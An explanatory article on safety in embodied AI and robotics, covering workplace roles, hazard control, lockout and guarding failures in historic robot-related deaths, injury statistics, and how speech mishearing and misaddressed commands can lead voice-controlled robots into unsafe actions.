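# Human Interaction and Safety Protocol Failures in Embodied AI

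## The people, machines and procedures in a robot deployment

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a robot or a vehicle. The term covers delivery robots, humanoids, self-driving cars and factory arms that run on learned software. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, concede that the name is partly marketing, used to set recent products apart from decades of ordinary robotics. But there is also a real difference, which Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, identify as learning. Many robots replay a stored program or follow a remote control, while an embodied AI system runs a learned loop of perception, reasoning and action.

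People instruct, watch and repair a working robot, or just walk past it. Their actions and their beliefs about the robot affect whether anyone gets hurt. A safety protocol is the agreed set of rules, steps and technical checks that these people and their machines must follow to prevent harm. Some of it is built into hardware and software, and the rest depends on people remembering to do it.

### One request, from microphone to motor

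Take a hospital robot with wheels, an arm and a gripper. A visitor asks it to bring her father some water.

A microphone picks up the sentence and speech-recognition software turns it into text. Cameras capture the corridor, the bed and the cup. The visitor can affect the outcome by mumbling, or by pointing at one bed while naming another. Other people can affect it without knowing, such as a nurse talking across the room or a cleaner who has parked a trolley in front of the door. Errors at this stage tend to cause errors in later ones. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, describe how a misclassified object leads to faulty reasoning, then to an unsafe plan, then to a dangerous action.

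The planner, often a language model, turns the request into a sequence of actions: drive to the ward kitchen, fill a cup, come back, set the cup on the bedside table. Whether this plan is safe depends partly on facts the visitor left out, such as whether her father is fasting before an operation. A nurse would know and could tell the robot if it asked, so the nurse is part of the system even without operating the robot. Months earlier, engineers at the integrator, the company that fitted the robot to this hospital, decided which requests the planner may accept and which patient records, if any, it can read.

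For the physical work, many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot movements. Perlo and colleagues describe this as next-token prediction, in which the model outputs the next small piece of movement much as a chatbot outputs the next piece of a word. No programmer specifies the arm's path in advance. The patient has the most influence at this step, because reaching for the cup early changes the scene while the arm is moving.

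A motor controller then converts each commanded movement into current for the motors and corrects the joints when they stray from their targets. This only works if the hardware is in good order, which depends on the maintenance worker. Feng and colleagues list calibration drift, worn components and slack in the joints among the faults that can degrade sensing or control without any malice. They also include a cloud layer, through which a manufacturer sends software updates, so an engineer who has never seen the ward can change how the robot behaves there.

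The robot also has safety functions, which are built and tested to a stated reliability and work independently of the planner. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes their usual parts: a sensor, logic that processes its signal, and an output that switches or controls the machine. On the hospital robot, a laser scanner near the floor might detect a leg and trigger a protective stop, which is an automatic halt. Someone at the integrator chose how far out the scanner detects legs. A person who presses the red button triggers an emergency stop. Engineers grade each safety function by how rarely it fails dangerously, and they require a better grade where an injury would be worse, where people spend longer near the danger, or where they have less chance of getting out of the way.

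The planner deals with the meaning of a request and the safety functions with distance, speed and force, so both can miss a harm. A scanner can detect the father's legs but cannot determine whether he may drink. Filtering the planner's text is not enough either, because text-based guardrails do not verify that an action stays within the limits of the hardware or the room, as Feng and colleagues point out. A robot can therefore pass every onboard check, complete the request, and still injure the patient. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that success at the task does not establish safety, and that assessors have to judge the integrated system under its real operating conditions, whatever the evidence for any single component.

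### Who is near the robot, and what they know

A successful factory deployment often involves operators, supervisors, technicians, engineers, safety specialists and system integrators, according to the Australian Cobotics Centre (2026), which works on robots that share tasks with people. Much writing about robots describes only one worker and one machine. The four roles below cover most of the people who could be injured by a robot or could prevent such an injury. They are a trimmed version of a list that Jean Scholtz developed and that Scholtz and Bahrami used in *Human-Robot Interaction* to work out what each person needs to know.

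| Role | Can see | Can control | Knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Operator**: gives the robot tasks or directly controls it | The robot itself, or its camera feed and status display | The task, sometimes each movement | Some of the commands it accepts; ideally also its current mode and any obstacles close to it |
| **Supervisor**: watches the robot, on site or remotely, and steps in when needed | Planned route, task list and sensor data, often for several robots | Pause, stop, takeover | The robot's progress and surroundings, as far as the display conveys them |
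| **Maintenance worker**: inspects, adjusts and repairs the robot | The inside of the machine and its logs | Power, parts and settings, perhaps including those of the safety functions | The hardware in detail; not always what the robot will do next if the power is on |
| **Bystander**: is near the robot but neither operates nor supervises it | The outside of the robot | Own position; an emergency stop, if there is one within reach | Whatever they can guess |

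*Hector UI* (2025) describes an interface for supervising rescue robots. The supervisor sees the planned path and the status of each task, and can pause or stop the robots' work at any moment, but must halt the mission before changing it. *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent* (2023) calls somebody in this position an observer, who mostly watches but must be ready to take control.

Bystanders have the least information about how a robot works. *An extended framework for characterizing social robots* (2019) notes that a bystander may be able to trigger some of a robot's actions, most likely without having been told which ones. Scholtz and Bahrami tried to measure how well untrained people understand a robot. They showed 20 students a Sony AIBO, a toy robot dog that responded to voice, buttons and what its camera picked up, and asked how they thought they could interact with it. Two students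 named all three ways, three named none, and seven expected some kind of remote control. After ten minutes of play, students still had trouble telling when a behaviour had ended, and several blamed themselves for not understanding the dog. The study was a trial run of a method, using a toy and a group of young science students, so its numbers are weak evidence. Understanding a robot is probably harder in a hospital corridor, where bystanders don't get ten minutes of practice first.

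People also change roles without noticing. The visitor was a bystander until she asked for water, which made her an operator with no additional training. The European Union's Machinery Regulation defines the roles differently. Its term "operator" includes anyone who installs, adjusts, cleans, repairs or moves a machine, so a maintenance worker counts as one. It has a separate term, "exposed person", for anyone wholly or partly inside a danger zone. The visitor, her father and the technician can all be exposed persons at once, whatever their other roles.

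### Hazard, risk and the order of protection

A hazard is a condition that can cause harm. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. A cup of near-boiling water in a robot's gripper is a hazard anywhere, but the risk is low in an empty kitchen and high beside an occupied bed.

Safety engineers use a risk assessment to choose protective measures for a robot's hazards. OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, describes a task-by-task version for factories. A team lists every task people will do in or near the robot's space, including minor ones such as replacing the lamp above it. For each task, it writes down the hazards, then rates how bad the injury could be, how often or how long the worker is exposed, and whether the worker could sense the danger and get away. The ratings give a risk level, which determines how strong the protection has to be. Two identical robots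 in one plant need separate assessments because one may stand next to a wall and the other next to a walkway.

Safety measures follow a fixed order of preference. Under European Union law, a manufacturer must first remove the hazard by design or, where that is impossible, minimise the risk. It must then protect people against the remaining risk, and only then inform users about any risk still left and specify training or protective equipment. *Hierarchy of Controls*, a guide for employers from the CDC, the US public-health agency, divides the same idea into five steps: elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls (training, work rules, restricted access) and personal protective equipment.

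For the hospital robot, removing the hazard could mean dispensing only cool water, in a plastic cup with a lid. The laser scanner belongs to the second step because it protects people from a hazard that remains, the moving robot. Under European law, such a scanner is a "protective device", and the word "guard" refers only to physical barriers such as fences. The last group includes a sign on the door, a staff training session and a rule that a nurse must approve every drink. It also includes lockout/tagout, in which a worker isolates a machine from its energy sources and locks and labels the isolation points before starting work. The emergency stop is a special case because European law makes it a backup to other safeguards. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that the relevant technical standard also treats it as complementary.

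Warnings, training and procedures come last because, according to the CDC guide, they take significant and continuing effort from workers and their supervisors, while the higher measures work without much human involvement. A new night nurse has to know a rule, remember it and have time to follow it, but a lid works without any of that. OSHA names time pressure as a source of robot hazards, because rushed workers skip shutdown steps and fail to notice where their colleagues are standing. It says the most common human error in programming and integration is overfamiliarity, which leads people who know the machine well to put themselves in its way.

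Procedures are still useful. OSHA accepts that protective gear can be the best answer to some hazards, such as heat, and a technician who has to troubleshoot a robot with the power on may be working with some of the usual safeguards inactive, and so depend largely on careful procedure. The ranking also determines who should act first. Under the approach OSHA describes for robots, responsibility falls mainly on the manufacturer and the integrator, then on the employer. A manufacturer that could have removed a hazard through design should not rely on the robot's users to avoid it.

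### From the fenced cell to the hospital ward

A fenced industrial arm repeating a fixed program is about the easiest case for this method. According to OSHA, its movements are predictable as long as the workpiece and the surroundings stay the same. Guards keep workers out during automatic operation, and if a worker does enter the guarded space, in most circumstances the robot goes into a safe state. A complex program can still contain movements so rare that nobody expects them. But the assessors can at least aim to list every task, and everyone who does those tasks is an employee who can be trained.

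A robot that takes open-ended requests among untrained people removes several of those supports at once. The first is the list of tasks. The European Union requires that control systems with self-evolving behaviour keep a machine within its "defined task and movement space". The hospital robot's movement space is easy to define with a map of the ward, but it is much less clear what the defined task would be for a machine sold on its ability to take requests its designers did not think of. Standards have also moved away from ready-made lists, though for other reasons. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2011 edition of the main standard for industrial robots named six areas that a risk assessment had to consider, including maintenance, cleaning and unexpected start-up. The 2025 edition replaces these with a single requirement to follow the general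 method for machinery, which leaves more to the assessor's judgement.

Robots deployed in public spaces also have no fence separating them from people. Memmesheimer and colleagues, whose panel included German occupational-safety and product-certification experts, evaluated a sweeping robot in a pedestrian underpass. The robot followed its cleaning plan without malfunctioning, driving parallel to a wall about two metres away. When it turned on the spot at the end of its lane, it left pedestrians a gap about 60 centimetres wide.

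Memmesheimer and colleagues argue that most existing safety standards fit only healthy working adults who have been introduced to the risks of their workplace. One standard, for example, specifies test cylinders and cones in a dark material that resembles black corduroy trousers. Public places contain children and elderly people who may not recognise a danger or manage to avoid it, and hospitals have more such people than most. The industrial standards also consider harm to one person at a time, and mostly direct harm. A robot that collects litter could cause harm indirectly by picking up somebody's medical supplies, or by knocking over a charcoal grill and scattering the embers.

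The assumption that accidents begin with a fault is also weakening. Feng and colleagues describe robot safety as growing in three stages, from preventing component failures, to limiting physical contact, to what they call behavioural safety, which concerns hazards that come from the system's own decisions while every part works as built. Perlo and colleagues give the example of a humanoid that sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table.

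Older practice is still useful. Feng and colleagues stress that the later stages add to the earlier ones rather than replace them. Standards exist for personal-care robots and for commercial floor cleaners, and the floor-cleaner standard at least mentions crowds. The experts on the German panel adapted industrial test procedures, such as checks of the emergency stop and of obstacle detection, for public places. But without a fence or a closed list of tasks, the strong measures at the top of the order cover less, and more of the protection depends on warnings, training and procedures. These were already the weakest measures, and they now have to work on visitors and patients who have had no training.

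Accidents in such a deployment can start with people's actions, as when a technician reaches into a machine that still has power, a supervisor reacts too late, or a visitor trusts the robot more than its record justifies. They can also start with instructions. The robot may mishear a request, misinterpret an ambiguous one, or carry out a clear one that is dangerous for the particular patient. Other accidents start when procedures fail, including those meant for emergencies, as when a robot stops as designed but blocks a door that a crash team needs.

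## How shutdown and guarding procedures fail when people enter a robot's workspace

A robot that has stopped moving may still be on and waiting for a signal from a sensor. When the signal arrives, the robot will resume its program even if someone is in the way. In June 2016 the assembly line at the Ajin USA plant in Cusseta, Alabama, stopped, and a 20-year-old worker, Regina Allen Elsea, went into a robotic station to clear a sensor fault. The robot restarted and crushed her. Claims Journal's *OSHA Cites Alabama Plant for Hazards After Robotic Machine Kills Woman* (2016) reports that OSHA found the plant had no procedures to keep machinery from starting during maintenance.

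Factories try to prevent such deaths in two ways, both of which rely on assumptions about what workers will do. Lockout/tagout removes the energy from a machine before anyone goes in. Guarding uses fences, gates and sensors to keep people away from a machine that still has power, or to stop the machine when they get close.

### What each barrier assumes about the worker

Anandan (2015), in *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine*, an article for the US robotics trade association, explains the core of lockout/tagout. A full version runs roughly like this:

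1. The worker identifies every source of energy in the machine. Besides electricity, these can include compressed air, hydraulic pressure, a spring under tension or a raised part that could drop.
2. The worker warns people nearby and shuts the machine down in the normal way.
3. The worker disconnects each energy source at its isolation point.
4. The worker puts a personal lock on each disconnect, with a tag that identifies who put it there. Only that person may take the lock off.
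5. The worker releases or blocks any energy still stored in the machine.
6. The worker tries to start the machine, to check that nothing happens.
7. When the job is done and everyone is clear, the worker removes the lock and restores the power.

The lockout procedure depends on the worker knowing every energy source, having time for seven steps, and being able to do the job with the machine's power off. The last condition is often not met. Patrick Davison, who directed standards for the trade association, notes in Anandan's article that nobody can program a robot that has no power. Mike Taubitz, a former global safety director at General Motors, estimates that about 95% of breakdown repairs need power at some point. His figure is a guess based on experience, not a measurement, but even if the true share were half that, full lockout would be unsuitable for many repairs.

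Relying on a fence means assuming that nobody will climb it or have a reason to. An interlocked gate has a switch that cuts the robot's power when the gate opens. This protects people only if they enter through the gate and have all left by the time it closes. A light curtain is a row of beams across an opening, and the robot stops when a hand or body breaks one. But a person who has stepped all the way through no longer breaks any beam. Engineers therefore tend to put a reset button outside the cell and rely on whoever presses it to check that the cell is empty, or add a pressure-sensitive mat that detects someone standing inside.

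Regulators have disagreed about how far a barrier must physically block entry. A report by 藤森 (Fujimori) on Japan's special rules for industrial robots, *産業用ロボットの特別規制について*, lists light beams, ultrasonic sensors and mats among the accepted substitutes for a fence. A rope or chain is also accepted if the employer puts up a no-entry sign and makes sure that every worker knows the rule. An American standard drafted in 1984 was stricter. According to the summary by Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986) in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, chains, ropes, railings and floor markings only warn people, and a more dangerous robot may need a six-foot chain-link fence with an interlocked gate.

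### Counting the deaths and injuries

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths in 26 years. The US government's census of fatal work injuries has no code for robots, so Layne searched the written description of each death for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read the matches to confirm that a robot had played a part. In 32 of the deaths (78%), the robot hit the person while moving under its own power. Twenty-four of the descriptions mention maintenance. Of the 17 that specify the work, 12 describe unjamming, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012) found a similar pattern in Japanese records, where accidents most often follow entry for maintenance and inspection.

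*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents in the severe-injury reports OSHA collected from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots accounted for 54 accidents and 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. Mobile robots accounted for 23 accidents and 27 injuries, mostly broken legs and feet. The paper concludes that guards need to detect individual hands and feet, since a sensor that responds only to a whole body can miss fingers.

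The largest collection comes from Ohio. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) had three reviewers read each of the 2,399 claims that matched their keywords, and kept 1,076. About 85% were for medical care or no more than seven days off work. Six claims for permanent total disability made up roughly half the total cost. Yearly claims fell by 51% over the two decades, and Suresh and colleagues suggest new safety standards may have contributed.

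That explanation is plausible, but the fall doesn't establish it. Suresh and colleagues didn't have reliable employee counts for every firm, so they couldn't calculate a rate, and none of these datasets records how many hours people worked near robots. A plant might have fewer injuries because its robots are safer, or because fewer people work beside them. The Ohio data also end in 2020, when the pandemic closed many factories. The deaths in Layne's data, by contrast, hardly changed, with seven to nine in each period of five or six years. Over roughly the same time, worldwide installations of industrial robots rose from about 50,000 a year to 400,000. If American factories followed that trend, deaths per robot probably fell, but calculating the risk to workers would require exposure figures that nobody has collected.

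Keyword searches also miss relevant cases and include irrelevant ones. Layne believes the 41 deaths are an undercount, partly because the search left out terms such as "manipulator". OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "robot" list 20 accidents from January 2019 to February 2024. OSHA marks nine as fatal, but one of those is titled "Employee Dies Of Natural Causes". The other eight confirm that deaths continued after the period Layne studied.

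The Ohio claim descriptions are only one to three sentences long, and in 55% of them the reviewers couldn't tell whether the robot had a cage. Only 10 of Layne's 41 cases mention a robotic cell, cage or curtain at all, so the data can't show how often a guard was missing and how often somebody went around it. The share of death descriptions that mention maintenance rose from 42% in the first half of Layne's period to 73% in the second. This rise may reflect fuller descriptions rather than growing danger, because the census gave its staff more space to write from 2011. Layne treats the counts as lower bounds.

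Suresh and colleagues coded 76% of the claims as "collaborative". This is better understood as the share of cases in which someone was working with a robot in some way, not necessarily with one of the newer arms designed to work beside people. The category covers applications such as assembly, material handling, inspection and welding, so it probably includes a worker who loads parts for an ordinary welding robot. The claims also begin in 2001, more than ten years before the first safety standards for collaborative arms mentioned in the paper.

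Layne judged that most of the deaths involved traditional industrial robots, and 87% of the Ohio claims involved robots on a fixed base. Neither study sorts robots by whether they run learned software, so their percentages are a poor guide to how often a humanoid or a hospital robot will hurt somebody. But the same sequence of events can also occur with those robots, in which a machine stops, someone goes in to attend to it, and it starts again.

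### Four deaths, decision by decision

A barrier can be absent, bypassed by someone who goes around it, or defeated by someone who disables it. Each problem calls for a different repair.

Robert Williams worked for Ford in Michigan, where Litton had built an automated storage system for parts. In January 1979, the system malfunctioned, and he entered its third level to investigate. A transfer vehicle hit him from behind and crushed him, according to the Michigan Court of Appeals' *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987). Layne reports that the machine kept running and that no one found him for half an hour.

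The system had a lockout. In the Michigan Supreme Court case *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989), Litton alleged that Ford had agreed to keep staff out of the storage area unless the lockout was on. It also alleged that Ford let Williams in while the lockout was off and had not sent him to Litton's training. If so, people bypassed an existing safeguard. The courts never had to decide whether this was true, because they held that Litton couldn't recover its money from Ford in any case. A jury had already found Litton negligent and awarded $10 million, and Litton later settled for less without admitting fault.

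In July 1981, Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Kawasaki plant in Japan, was servicing equipment next to a robot after someone noticed a fault. The robot's arm pressed into his back, and he died of internal injuries. Fujimori classes the death with accidents in which a robot suddenly resumes normal operation while a worker is inside its range making a temporary fix. Press reports from 1981 instead say that Urada jumped over a barrier that would have cut the power if he had opened it, then apparently started the robot by accident. The robot still had power in both accounts, and if the press reports are right, Urada bypassed a working interlock.

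Japan's workplace-safety regulations also had no section on industrial robots until 1983, when the government added one in response to this case. It requires a fence or equivalent protection while a robot is running, and the robot must be stopped before anyone cleans, inspects, repairs or adjusts it. Separate precautions apply to work that needs the robot to run.

In July 1984, an operator with 15 years of die-casting experience died after an accident involving a robot at a Michigan plant. Sanderson and colleagues visited the plant about a month after the accident, so the sequence of events is unusually clear. About once a minute, the robot took a casting from a machine, dipped it in a tank and fed it to a press. A safety rail with an interlocked gate stood in front of the robot, but it left a 32-inch gap at one end and a 19-inch gap at the other. The operator either climbed the rail or walked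 through a gap. He was carrying an air hose, so his colleagues thought he was clearing scrap metal off the floor.

The back of the robot swung round and pinned a worker against a steel safety pole meant to limit the arm if it moved erratically. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest. The operator at the next machine couldn't see him and came to look only after hearing a hose hiss for 10 to 15 minutes. Co-workers couldn't free him with the robot's handheld controller, but a manager eventually did with a controller from another robot. The worker died five days later.

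In this case the gate worked, but the operator bypassed it by going through or over a barrier that was partly missing. He had not shut the robot down in any way either. CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (1985) notes that another employee usually did the cleaning, with the robot on hold. It also calls this the first documented robot-related death in the United States, although Williams had died in the same state five years earlier.

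The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, describes a March 2018 accident in which a 63-year-old worker entered a robotic cell to troubleshoot and adjust a sensor. Wanting to watch the robots and confirm the repair, the worker then told the operator to restart the equipment. Three robots completed two cycles without trouble. During the third cycle, the worker entered the area of one of them. The robot came down, struck the worker's head and pushed it onto a fixture, where a probe pierced the skull.

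The worker chose not to use lockout because the purpose of the restart was to see the robots move. The entry does not describe the cell's guards. A fence and an interlocked gate should have kept people away from a robot in automatic operation, so they must have been absent, bypassed, defeated or faulty.

### Why trained people skip the steps

All four workers entered deliberately, three to deal with a fault and the fourth probably to tidy up. To a worker, either would look like doing the job well.

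Lockout procedures fail partly because they take time. The Michigan plant ran three shifts a day, and its employees had been working six and sometimes seven days a week. Each cycle took one minute, so the plant lost about one casting for every minute of downtime. Lockout takes time both before the repair and after it, when somebody has to remove the locks, restore air and hydraulic pressure, clear the alarms and return each robot to its starting position. When a scrap of metal takes ten seconds to remove, the procedure can take many times longer than the work.

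Some faults can only be found with the power on. Taubitz compares banning powered troubleshooting to telling a car mechanic never to run the engine with the bonnet open. The worker in 2018 had to see the sensor respond to moving robots, which would have been impossible with the cell locked out.

Experience can also lead workers to underestimate a danger. Colleagues in Michigan had seen the operator inside the robot's range before while it was running. They had warned him about it, as had the training course he finished three weeks before the accident, but in his own experience each earlier visit had ended well. CDC suggests he was overconfident. Sanderson and colleagues also raise the possibility that he was bored or felt he was part of a team with the robot, which he had nicknamed "Robby", but this is speculation because nobody could interview him. Neither he nor the managers had recognized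 the danger at the rear of the robot.

The 2018 worker had watched the robot complete two cycles without a fault. When a robot runs a fixed program, two cycles are a decent guide to where the arm will go next, though not to where it is safe to stand. They are a worse guide when the robot chooses its movements from camera images, because a person stepping into view changes the input. Relying on observed cycles was already dangerous around conventional robots and may be more dangerous around embodied AI.

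### Was it the worker or the design?

Sanderson and colleagues write that the victim's own behaviour may have been the major factor in the Michigan death. There is a fair case for this, since he had recent training, he had heard repeated warnings, the cleaning wasn't usually his task, and the robot could have been on hold. They also found that four people killed by robots in Japan were experienced and had deliberately or inadvertently broken existing safety measures. The International Labour Organization took a similar view in the 1980s, attributing most robot mishaps to human error that greater awareness could prevent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns*.

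Taubitz, who says he has done more than 80 fatality investigations, mostly disagrees. He finds that the task often requires what managers call a shortcut. At a car-parts supplier near Detroit, for example, a maintenance worker had spent 40 minutes disabling an interlock. An operator then entered the cell and the robot activated, though she escaped serious injury. Managers insisted that nobody may ever defeat an interlock, but the operator had to set a gauge that needed power, and opening the gate cut all the power. Taubitz told the managers that under their rule the plant would never run again. This is the clearest case here of a defeated barrier, and the cell's layout made it almost certain that someone would defeat it.

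Older surveys partly support him. CDC cites studies in which unauthorised entry accounted for 11.2% of robot injuries in Japan and 5.1% in Sweden, while programming and repair accounted for the largest share. So most of the injured were probably allowed to be where they were. The figures are from the 1970s and 1980s and cover injuries rather than deaths, so they can't establish what happened in any one case.

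The two explanations are compatible, and Sanderson and colleagues in effect hold both. They name the operator's behaviour, but also criticise the gaps in the rail, the pole that created the trap, and a layout that hid him from his colleagues. The plant responded by replacing the rail with a chain-link fence. Blaming the operator may be accurate, but it gives an employer little to change, since the plant had already tried training and warnings. The plant also had a chance to learn that its barrier didn't work each time a colleague saw him inside the rail.

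Better fences also have limits. Sanderson and colleagues note that employees sometimes climb over them, and that some European countries were moving towards less guarding in the 1980s to avoid a false sense of security. Less guarding doesn't seem like a general answer, given what happened to the Michigan operator, who had a partial barrier and plenty of warnings. But these observations do suggest that a fence around a task people need to do every hour will not keep them out for long.

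### Making the safe way in the easy one

A trapped-key system links the gate to the power supply. The key that opens the gate normally sits in the robot's control panel, and removing it cuts the power. While the worker has the key inside the cell, nobody outside can restart the robot. This guards against the kind of sudden restart that killed Elsea. The system takes seconds to use, so it is less disruptive than full lockout, but it doesn't release stored energy and so can't replace lockout for bigger repairs. A second person who follows the first into the cell also needs a key. The system also doesn't stop people from entering through a gap in a rail.

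For work that must be done with the power on, robots have a teaching mode that limits their speed while a person is close. The 1984 draft American standard required a slow speed for any robot capable of hazardous motion. Sanderson and colleagues objected that nobody had determined by experiment how slowly a robot must move for a worker to notice an unexpected movement and react (a later section covers speed limits).

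Teaching mode usually comes with a hold-to-run control, which lets the robot move only while someone keeps a switch pressed. This lets the person at risk decide when the robot moves. In 2018, by contrast, the operator restarted three robots in automatic mode for a colleague, who then walked in. The switch has to be hard to press by accident. OSHA's *Employee crushed to death by activated robot* describes a worker in 1994 who was adjusting a machine for a different wheel size while holding the robot's controls. He apparently activated the robot as he bent over the wheel, and it moved in and crushed him. Many newer controllers have a three-position switch, which stops the robot if the worker lets go or squeezes hard in a panic. A fault that appears only at full speed won't show up in slow motion, so the person checking for it needs to watch from outside the fence, through a window or on a camera.

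The strongest remedy is to let people clear faults without entering the robot's workspace. An air nozzle built into the Michigan cell could have blown the scrap off the floor. If the gauge near Detroit had had a separate power supply, the operator would have had no reason to want the interlock disabled. In Anandan's article, Doug Huston, who manages robot installations, lists other small jobs that people are tempted to go past the guards to do, such as changing the liner of a welding torch or pulling out tangled wire. Taubitz wants the integrator to ask before the sale how the customer will work when the robot breaks down. A later section covers hazard analysis, which is used to find these tasks in advance.

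Mobile robots are harder to guard because no fence separates them from people. Layne describes a worker who was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it reactivated and crushed him. A vehicle like that should stay stopped after its path clears until someone deliberately restarts it. In one of the Ohio claims, a worker reached underneath an automated guided vehicle for its safety switch, and the wheel ran over his hand. The isolation switch on such vehicles should be within reach of a person standing clear of the wheels.

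## Mishearing, ambiguity and unrequested movement

The workers in those accidents entered a machine's space, but a robot that takes spoken requests can also injure someone who stayed where they were, by acting on speech it has misunderstood. Suppose a care-home robot starts running a very hot bath. The resident may have said "don't run the bath yet" and the speech recogniser missed the first word. She may have asked for a hot bath but meant one cooler than the robot assumed. The request may also have come from a character on television, or the planner may have treated a remark about cold feet as an instruction.

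These four failures look identical from the corridor, but they need different fixes. A perfect transcript would have prevented only the one caused by the lost "don't".

### When the words come out wrong

Many planners, like the hospital robot's, work from a transcript and never receive the audio. *When Robots Mishear Us*, a paper from August 2026, simulated speech-recognition errors and combined them with SafeAgentBench and POEX, two existing safety benchmarks for robot planners. It found that the errors could lead embodied AI models to accept and carry out harmful instructions. Some errors kept the sentence's structure but made its meaning more ambiguous in a harmful way.

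Such errors are plausibly dangerous because a fluent sentence with one wrong word still looks like a request, whereas a garbled transcript will often get no response. The lost word may also be the one that would have made the planner refuse, as when "bleach" becomes "peach". Because the errors were simulated, the results cover what happens after a mishearing, not how often a robot on a ward would mishear.

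Standard accuracy scores are a poor guide to that frequency. In *Talking to Robots*, Pekarek-Rosin, Gachot and colleagues (2025) tested four speech recognisers on eight datasets of difficult speech. The systems had similar scores on standard benchmarks, but on these datasets they differed significantly in performance, bias and tendency to hallucinate, or output words that nobody spoke.

It also matters which words a system gets wrong. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) found substantial errors in every transcript it examined, often in names and pronouns. It focuses on high-stakes uses such as police investigations, but people also use names and pronouns to tell a robot whom to help. Transcribing "lift her up" as "lift it up" changes the target of the command but barely changes the system's accuracy score, because only one word is wrong.

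Robots sometimes miss part or all of a spoken command. In *VoicePilot* (2024), people gave spoken commands to a feeding robot, which beeped once it had detected its wake phrase, the words that switch on listening. Some participants spoke before the beep, so the robot missed the start of the command. *What Can You Say to a Robot?* (2025) compared three styles of robot conversation and counted 34 cases in which the robot didn't pick up the user's speech at all, and 13 cases of other recognition problems. Missing a whole request, unless it is "stop", is usually safer than missing only the beginning, because the person notices and repeats it. A command that loses its beginning may lose a word such as "don't" or "wait", which cancels or limits an instruction and often comes first in English.

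A system can also miss the end of a sentence by acting before the speaker has finished. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (Latif, Sandu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone saying "Fifty, sorry, fifteen" to a voice agent that acts after "fifty". It reports that self-corrections remain among the most consistent failures of voice systems that listen and speak at the same time. Software can often undo a premature entry in a form, but a robot that gives someone fifty millilitres of medicine instead of fifteen can't easily reverse the dose once the person has swallowed it.

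A language model could help correct the transcript by replacing unlikely words with likely ones. It may well fix "peach the bathroom floor", but it has little basis for choosing between "fifty" and "fifteen" when both make sense. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* suggests that human checkers would also find many of these errors very hard to spot.

Repeating the risky part of a request back to the speaker seems more promising. Participants in *What Can You Say to a Robot?* commented that confirmations helped and that the conversation was harder without them. A robot could repeat only "fifteen" aloud before measuring anything. *Should robots display what they hear?* (2025) warns designers that showing people the whole transcript may have unintended consequences. It looks closely at two video fragments of people with a robot and found that the display changed what those people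 treated as mutual understanding.

### When the words come from the wrong person

A robot can transcribe a sentence correctly and still be wrong to act on it, because the speaker may have been talking to somebody else. This is a bigger problem for robots than for chatbots, whose users type messages meant for them, because most of the sound a robot's microphone picks up has nothing to do with the robot.

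Latif and colleagues argue that voice systems have become much better at recognising speech than at deciding what to do about it. They cite a test with 278 customer-service tasks, in which a text-only agent succeeded on 85%. Voice agents succeeded on 31–51% with clean audio and 26–38% with realistic noise. Much of the gap was therefore present even without noise, and 79–90% of the failures were attributed to the agents' behaviour.

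Another benchmark they cite is closer to the bath problem. An audio language model chose the correct action in 96–97% of ordinary cases. When the same command came from a different speaker and the model should have stayed silent, it did so only 1% of the time. Latif and colleagues treat this result as preliminary, but it suggests that the model responded to the words and not to who said them, even though the recording contained evidence of the speaker's identity. On audio from smart glasses, which pick up both the wearer and people nearby, one model rejected 85.4% of side talk (speech not intended for the device), and 93.9% when it had spatial information from several microphones.

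Their remedy is a separate decision layer between the planner and the action, which chooses whether to act, wait, ask or stay silent. The robot should act only if the person was speaking to it, that person has the authority to ask for this action, and the system got the words right. The probability that all three conditions hold can't be higher than the probability of the least likely one. If there is a 99% chance that the robot got the words right but a 60% chance that somebody was addressing it, the probability that it should act is at most 60%, however good its speech recogniser is.

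On recorded audio, the decision layer cut the share of side talk that the agent acted on from 41% to 7–10%. It still served 83–85% of valid requests, assuming that people answered its questions successfully. In simulations with 200,000 proposed actions, the most useful evidence was whether the speaker was addressing the agent and who the speaker was. These gains are large, but they come from recordings and simulations rather than a working robot. Even the lowest rate, about one overheard remark in fourteen, would be alarming for a robot in a day room where people talk all afternoon.

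Xiao and Cossovich (2026), in *VoiceGuard*, tested a small physical robot arm mounted on a wheelchair. The intended users often can't push the arm away, and the microphone picks up their caregivers' voices as easily as their own. The system sends audio to a language model only after the phrase "Hey Rudi". If the user then speaks to a caregiver, the arm should do nothing. If the user says "bring that", the system should ask which object they mean. Xiao spoke 40 requests that the system supports and 20 that were ambiguous or meant for somebody else. The system handled 55 of the 60 correctly.

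That is encouraging for a prototype, but the person speaking had helped to build it, and people with weak or slurred speech would be a harder test. The total also combines easy and hard cases. If all five errors fell among the 20 difficult utterances, the system got only 75% of those right. "Stop" should work without a wake phrase, because a bystander who sees the arm about to hit somebody won't say the robot's name first. VoiceGuard therefore listens for "stop" at all times on the device (a later section covers stopping).

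Even when the right person is speaking, their words alone may not show what they mean. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) tested 28 voice systems on decisions that should depend on how the speaker sounds. The 23 systems that could also work from their own transcripts acted unsafely about 12 percentage points less often with the audio than with the transcripts. But the four leading systems still acted unsafely about 15 points more often than human volunteers in the same cases.

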